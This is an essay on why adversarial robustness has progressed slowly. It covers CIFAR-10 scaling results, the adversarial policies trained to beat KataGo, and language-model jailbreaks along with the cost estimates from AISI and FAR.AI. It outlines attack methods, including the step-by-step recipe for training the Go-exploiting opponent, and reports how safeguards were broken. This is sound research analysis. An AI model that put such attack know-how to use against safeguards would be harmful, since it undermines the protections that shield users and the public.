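The leaderboard contains several networks with the same 70-layer design, so comparing them shows roughly how much the extra images contributed. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues found that adding outside photographs to the training data raised this network's robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. A year later, other networks of this design reached 64.2% with a million generated images and 66.1% with 100 million, without any outside photographs. In 2023 Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% with only 50 million generated images because they had a better generator. The training settings also changed over these years, so not all of the improvement came from the images.

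Progress has almost stopped for networks trained only on the 50,000 original images. Their best listed result was 57.1% in October 2020 and 58.1% in 2024. The later network had half as many layers, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it. Still, researchers gained about one percentage point in four years of trying new losses, attacks and training schedules, even though they could reliably test what worked.

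The record has not changed since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, and the newest entry in Bunzel's July survey dates from 2024. The leaderboard would look much the same if nobody were updating it, so someone may have a slightly better network that was never added.

Researchers still work on CIFAR-10, but much of the recent work uses networks too small to compete for the record. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a small module that rescales the internal values of an 18-layer network. Before 2020, a paper might have reported only the module's 9.5-point gain in robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. The gain against AutoAttack is only 3 points, which brings robust accuracy to 47.3%.

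Other researchers try to reduce the computation that robust training needs. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studies training with one-step attacks, which takes much less computation than training with PGD but can fail suddenly. In one run, accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the data, while the network remained robust to the one-step attack. To fix this, Pan keeps a running average of the weights and reverts to it when robustness drops. This method gives 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, also with an 18-layer network. If computing power is the bottleneck, this is sensible work, though it does not improve the record.

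### How robustness grows with size

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to discover whether a lack of scale explains why the problem is still unsolved. They ran more than 230 training runs with over 10²² arithmetic operations in total:

1. Use image generators to produce seven sets of artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, ranging from poor to nearly realistic. Score each set by its FID, a statistical distance from real pictures that is 0 for a perfect match.
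2. Adversarially train networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million pictures, with almost no repeats.
3. Attack each network with 40 steps of PGD and record its loss.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights, the number of pictures and their quality.

For perfectly realistic pictures, the fitted formula is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

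where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training pictures. The first term is the cost of having too small a network, the second the cost of having too few pictures, and the last is what remains when both are unlimited. A second fit converts the loss to robust accuracy, which is about 1.26 − 0.75*L*. With pictures from the best available generator, whose FID was 1.65, the 9.89 becomes about 7.5 and the 0.48 becomes about 0.56.

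The researchers trained their best network, which has 366 million weights, on 500 million images, counting repeats. These came from 300 million distinct images, with one real photograph for every seven generated. The formula predicts a robust accuracy of about 74% for that network and dataset size, and the network scored 73.71%. The formula also worked for two sets of images that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

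The exponents are small, so each improvement requires a large increase in weights or images. Doubling the number of weights shrinks the first term by only about 15%, and doubling the number of images shrinks the second by about the same proportion. Starting from the best network, ten times as much computation would add about 2.4 points of robust accuracy at the same image quality, and another tenfold increase would add 1.8. Even with unlimited weights and images, robust accuracy would level off at about 84% with today's generated images and about 90% with perfect ones.

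The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, and that training a network to match them would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is about 700 million times the 1.4 × 10²¹ operations used for the best network, or more than 29 doublings. The computation would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. According to the formula, the best use of that much computation would be to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion perfect pictures, and the network would still fall about a percentage point short of the limit.

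These numbers are extrapolated more than nine powers of ten beyond the largest run used for the fit, so the exponent in 10³⁰ could easily be off by several. The limit is also uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that treats image quality differently, and it gives a limit of about 87%. But near the present scale, where the formula is well tested, more computation already raises robust accuracy only slightly.

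The study also found that some of the computation used to train earlier leading networks was wasted. The 2023 network of Wang and colleagues had 267 million weights, too many for the number of images it was trained on. With the same computation, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images scored 71.6%, almost a percentage point higher. Better settings gave the same robustness with about 20% less computation. Researchers could have discovered this earlier, since similar studies of language models had appeared in 2020 and 2022. However, a 20% reduction is tiny compared with a shortfall of several hundred millionfold.

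### Attacked pictures that no longer match their labels

To find out why the formula levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions, noted whether they were confident in each label, and then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions too.

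On average, the three people got about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures right, and GPT-4 got 44%. Assuming the people would have named the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the limit in the formula.

The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if two of the four people had given the original label, or if one had given it with confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had made the picture look like another class. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human average rises to 96.5%.

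The study was small, and its three participants all worked on the project. They also misread more than a tenth of the original pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the attack didn't cause every error. The attack was designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against one aimed at them. Even so, the direction of the result is plausible. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attacks computed against robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. If a network relies on the same features as people, an attack can fool it only by changing those features, so the benchmark becomes less valid as networks improve.

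About a quarter of the failures that the benchmark now records may therefore not be genuine failures. This flaw in the benchmark did little to hold back earlier progress, because about 90% was achievable when the best score was only 44%.

### What robust networks lose on ordinary pictures

Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks on such pictures. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models average 87.5%, 12 points below the best ordinary network. Part of that gap exists because robust models often use older designs. The gap is 7.6 points when they are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust models average 5.9 points below the best ordinary network. The average gap to the best ordinary network is larger on harder datasets, at 18 points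 on ImageNet and 29 on CIFAR-100.

Bunzel argues that papers on robust models almost never show this comparison. The survey measured the gap but did not count how many papers omit the comparison, and there are exceptions. Mądry and colleagues, for example, reported that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. Bunzel doesn't suspect dishonesty. Researchers in this area compare their models with earlier robust ones, often use architectures with no published results from ordinary training, and sometimes add training data that would complicate a comparison.

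A company choosing a model needs to know how much accuracy on unaltered pictures was lost in making it robust, but leaving this out of papers can't have kept robust accuracy low. The loss has been shrinking, since today's best network makes about half as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as Mądry and colleagues' did. So the robust score alone somewhat understates the field's progress.

### Ordinary training on billions of pictures

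Ordinary networks might also become robust without special effort, as companies train them on more photographs. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 such models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Their attacks were cruder than PGD and had no perturbation budget. The attacks shifted colours, laid geometric patterns over the picture, pasted in other objects, added blur and similar damage, or replaced photographs with drawings and other artistic versions of the same subjects.

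Models with ten times as much training data were fooled 3.2 percentage points less often. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times as much data accounted for a drop of only about half a point, compared with 12.5 points for ten times as many weights. These estimates are rough because few models are large but trained on little data, or small but trained on a lot. The most robust model was trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures, less than one hundredth of the number in the largest collection. In a test with the strongest geometric pattern, people named more than 93% of the pictures correctly, while even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right.

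These results don't carry over directly to tiny pixel changes, which Zimmerli and colleagues did not test. Ordinary training has a much worse record against those changes. The ordinarily trained network that RobustBench lists for comparison has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and the extra images that Carmon and colleagues collected helped only with adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that data and network size matter about equally for adversarial training.

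### Where the missing 26 points go

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives a rough way to divide the distance between the record and a perfect score:

| Source of the shortfall | Points | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few pictures and too small a network, at today's picture quality | 10 | Far more computation |
| Imperfect generated pictures | 6 | Better image generators |
| Errors left at the formula's limit | 10 | A valid benchmark for perhaps 7 of the points, and a different method for the rest |

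The first row is the clearest evidence for intrinsic hardness. Robust accuracy improves with scale, but further gains soon require an impractical amount of it. The second row shows a milder kind of hardness, because image generators keep improving anyway.

Misdirected effort explains most of the third row, where the target is partly invalid, and the point or so that the earlier leaders lost by choosing network sizes poorly. It may explain more if the leaderboard narrowed the range of methods researchers tried. A public ranking rewards small improvements to a method that already scores well, and the rules excluded some alternatives. The purification results give little reason to think that the rules excluded something better, but they aren't evidence about methods that researchers never tried.

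Neither explanation fully accounts for the first row. The formula describes one family of networks trained in one way, so solving CIFAR-10 by this method would take 10³⁰ operations, but a better method might need far fewer. Human vision suggests that a better method is possible. Someone who looks at three things a second for sixteen hours a day takes in about 1.3 billion views in twenty years. That is less than three times as many pictures as the best network saw, and only a small fraction of those views show the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. The comparison leaves out evolution, so it doesn't show how easily anyone could build such a learner. Researchers may not have found a better method because it is very hard to find, or because few people with enough computing power have looked since 2024.

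## Go programs and language models as later trials

Nearly all the failed defences described so far protected image classifiers, and many were tested on the same benchmark. Go programs and large language models have since come under similar attack. Go programs have an undisputed goal, because every game has a winner. Companies that own large language models can lose money when attacks succeed. If robustness research was slow only because of its benchmark or researchers' habits, defenders should have done better in at least one of these areas.

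### A game with a clear winner

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the most promising moves. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it plays much better than any person.

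*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) explains why a Go program should be easier to protect than an image classifier. An attacker can make only legal moves. The program has also trained against an opponent playing to beat it, so playing well and resisting attack should not conflict. A robust player also exists in principle, because Go is a finite game without luck or hidden information and therefore has a perfect strategy, although no computer could work it out.

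Go has no perturbation budget, so Tseng and colleagues needed another definition of robustness. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders no person would make, that opponents need a lot of computation to learn to beat, and that can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, so it knew less than the usual attacker on CIFAR-10. The method works like this:

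1. Freeze a version of KataGo so that it stops learning.
2. Let a new network with random weights play against it. Train the new network only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When the new program looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the new program wins often enough, switch to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

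The first opponent took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the opponent lost all 1,000 of its games against the corrected program.

When they repeated the training against the corrected program, the new opponent learned a different trick. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. Training this opponent took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the opponent still won 36 games out of 50.

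The attacking program plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the program's strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

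### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against versions with this defence. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

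Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, which had practised on more than twice as many of these positions. One new opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It used a trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The developer added examples of this trick and of newer rings to the practice positions. Another opponent then used a ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

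The second defence was closer to the adversarial training used for images. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. The final version could beat every earlier opponent, but the ninth opponent still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another opponent, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 positions, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo. It won only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence made attacks harder.

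For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness. Even the original opponent, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 positions per move.

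| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on trap positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

(Each row shows an opponent trained or retrained against that program or a close relative of it.)

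### What the Go results rule out

A flawed benchmark can't explain these failures, because a lost game is a real failure, whereas some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer match their labels. Weak testing can't explain them either, because Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents against every defence, including the two they had built. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the original attack, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well a defence worked.

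Lack of effort could still be the explanation. Only a few people worked on the problem, and KataGo's official training never devoted more than a few tenths of a percent of its practice games to these positions. Tseng and colleagues list several methods they did not try, including training a population of players with different styles and aiming directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which has worked in poker and the board game Stratego. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so a more efficient way to find attacks would allow many more rounds.

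Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness. In an idealised form, self-play provably leads to a strategy nobody can exploit, but in practice a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. If self-play is the cause, Go belongs under the fourth reason on Bubeck and colleagues' list, that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. People can learn to avoid the ring trap from a short explanation, so the knowledge KataGo lacks isn't complicated, but nobody has managed to train a network that applies it to every kind of ring.

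The Go results therefore count against the idea that poor tests and a bad target were the main obstacles to robustness. They are weaker evidence of intrinsic hardness, because two small teams and one developer could easily have missed a good method.

### Problems that are harder to define

Language models have attracted far more researchers. Many of them study jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce something its safeguards should block, such as help with making a weapon. In February 2025 Rando and colleagues released the paper they later retitled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the four who wrote it, had helped run the re-tests of image defences.

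They argue that the new problems are harder even to define. For images, the perturbation budget roughly ensures that the correct label stays the same, since replacing a cat with a dog would not be an interesting attack. For language models, a dangerous answer is dangerous whatever the user typed, so there is no natural limit on the input. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, and non-experts often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

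The new problems are also harder to solve. Adversarial training needs a strong automatic attack that can run at every training step. PGD works on images because brightness values can change by tiny amounts, but text consists of separate words and symbols, so gradients are much less useful. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks on language models than programs did. A defence trained on a weak automatic attack may fail against one devised by a person, much as networks trained on one-step attacks failed against PGD.

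Results are harder to check as well. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence filters answers with a similar model, it can get a nearly perfect score while letting through harmful answers that the judge also misses. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so a fair test has to measure how useful the model remains. Companies change their models without announcing it, so someone who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

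Rando and colleagues show the same change in six areas of research. One is unlearning, which originally meant removing the influence of a single training example. Success was defined exactly as matching a model that had never seen the example, and some methods achieve this. With language models, the aim is often to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can list every example to remove or say exactly what the model should still know.

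### The return of the toy problem

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues complained that the small-change problem was too artificial. Rando and colleagues now recommend well-defined sub-problems of much the same kind. They concede that the new problems may look messier partly because researchers have finally turned to real security. Researchers could have set up toy versions of jailbreaking, for example by limiting how much of the input an attacker controls, but mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues see value in demonstrating a real danger even if nobody can measure it precisely, but for scientific understanding they prefer problems on which researchers can tell whether they have made progress.

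Many researchers switched to a more realistic problem, and by this account progress became harder to achieve and to see. This suggests that the old target was not the main obstacle, but the evidence is weak because the systems changed at the same time and became far larger.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model should never give instructions for making explosives, whereas an image classifier must label some pictures "cat" and not others. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard even to check that a model never reveals it. They add that detectors for adversarial images once looked promising for similar reasons and later failed.

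Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They favour the misdirected effort explanation, attributing the past lack of progress largely to a narrow focus on improving benchmark scores without rigorous evaluation. One of the simpler tasks they propose is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives one particular input. Because that input exists, the attacker's goal is certainly achievable, and nobody needs to judge whether an answer is harmful.

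Schwinn and colleagues also give arguments against such tasks. A real attacker has to get past filters and monitoring as well as the model, and may use weaknesses that a simplified task leaves out. Language models may also improve so quickly that results on small problems soon become outdated. The first objection repeats the 2018 complaint, and research on images supports it, because robustness to small pixel changes gave little protection against cruder attacks.

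### Who will re-test the defences?

Schwinn and colleagues count more than fifty image defences that outside researchers broke. They expect fewer such re-tests for language models, because many researchers will lack the money or the incentive. Even the smallest language models in the usual comparisons have more than 7 billion weights, compared with 366 million in the best CIFAR-10 network, and attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of human work.

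One check from the 2019 guidelines, that an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, no longer works well either. Attacks on language models usually have no budget limit, and at the time automatic attacks often failed even against undefended models. It is therefore hard to tell whether an attack failed because the test was weak or because the defence worked.

Re-testing has continued so far, and in 2025 adaptive attacks again defeated published defences. AI agents that can attack a defence for a few dollars may also make re-testing cheaper than Schwinn and colleagues expected.

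Some outside testing has moved to publicly funded organisations with special access. For example, OpenAI describes ongoing testing of its safeguards against biological misuse by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Testers with this kind of access can probably find more than those without it. But the testing depends on the company's agreement, and other researchers can't easily repeat it the way they could when an image defence came with its code and weights.

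### Safeguards with money behind them

Companies that sell language models combine several safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that look for misuse, and searches past activity for signs of it. Schwinn and colleagues think filters may work better for language models than they did for images. A tiny pixel change has no meaning for a filter to recognise, but a request for help with a weapon does.

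Developers of language models can lose more from a failed defence than most designers of image defences ever could. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic had dealt with the problem, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (2026).

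The effort has had measurable results. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests at AISI, where Davies leads attacks on new models with the companies' cooperation. His team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across many harmful requests. The team broke one model in about ten minutes but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. AISI reports this as a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse. The comparison probably overstates the improvement a little, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew.

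Davies attributes the improvement to targeted investment rather than to more intelligent models. Across the models in a large public competition, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The Go results also suggest that skill alone does not make a system robust. Protection is strongest where companies have concentrated their effort. Breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful subjects.

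*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July comparison of four leading models. FAR.AI, the research organisation where Tseng worked on Go, ran the same automatic attacks against each model and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

Finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000. It attributes the difference to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, and says that developers of the weaker models could catch up by adopting methods already in use elsewhere.

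OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, OpenAI credits new training techniques and says the improvement extends to longer exchanges. The 59% figure looks low for Sol, which withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. The attacks differed, but another likely reason is that OpenAI was measuring the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI's attacks also had to get past the classifiers around it.

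### A higher cost is not worst-case robustness

These results bear on two more objections that Rando and colleagues consider. The first is that extra layers of defense may make failures rare enough without solving the underlying problem. They accept that such layers protect users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. The second is that newer models are already harder to attack. They reply that robustness has improved much more in the average case than in the worst case.

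A model that rarely fails on a single jailbreak attempt can still be likely to fail eventually. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In its latest figures, from November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may notice someone who keeps trying.

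By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated method for finding them in the best-defended systems, which also weakens the claim that the best attacks come from people. The two models that resisted attack in July faced only FAR.AI's attacks, and FAR.AI says its result is no "certificate of safety". XOOMAR, in a post on DEV Community, cites a similar result from Anthropic, whose outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This is better evidence than most image defences had, but it can't show that no such jailbreak exists.

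A language model with a universal jailbreak scores worse than the best image classifiers. If one attack works on more than three quarters of harmful requests, the model resists fewer than a quarter of them. The best CIFAR-10 network still classifies about three quarters of pictures correctly when the attacker designs a new change for each one. But that attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, whereas someone attacking a language model can type anything.

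Making attacks hard enough can be as good as worst-case robustness. An attacker could in principle break the cipher AES by trying every key, but even the shortest keys allow 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, far too many to try. Seven hours of an expert's time or $14,000 is a serious obstacle for a casual attacker but a small one for a government. Attacks can also become easier as attackers improve. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences have improved, and thinks the problem is a long way from being solved.

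The companies seem to expect further jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks when it re-released Fable 5. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on the one used for software flaws. The ratings are based on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*). Anthropic also limits who can use its least restricted models. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards, and only Fable is available for general use.

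The companies' progress gives some support to the misdirected effort explanation, because focused, well-funded work produced a kind of improvement within months that hundreds of papers on image defences had not. But some of that improvement depends on restricting the attacker. Users of a commercial model can't see its weights or remove its filters, and the company can close their accounts. Davies reports much less progress on models whose weights anyone can download, which his team found about 15 times easier to break. Attackers have the same access to those models as they do to image classifiers in the CIFAR-10 work.
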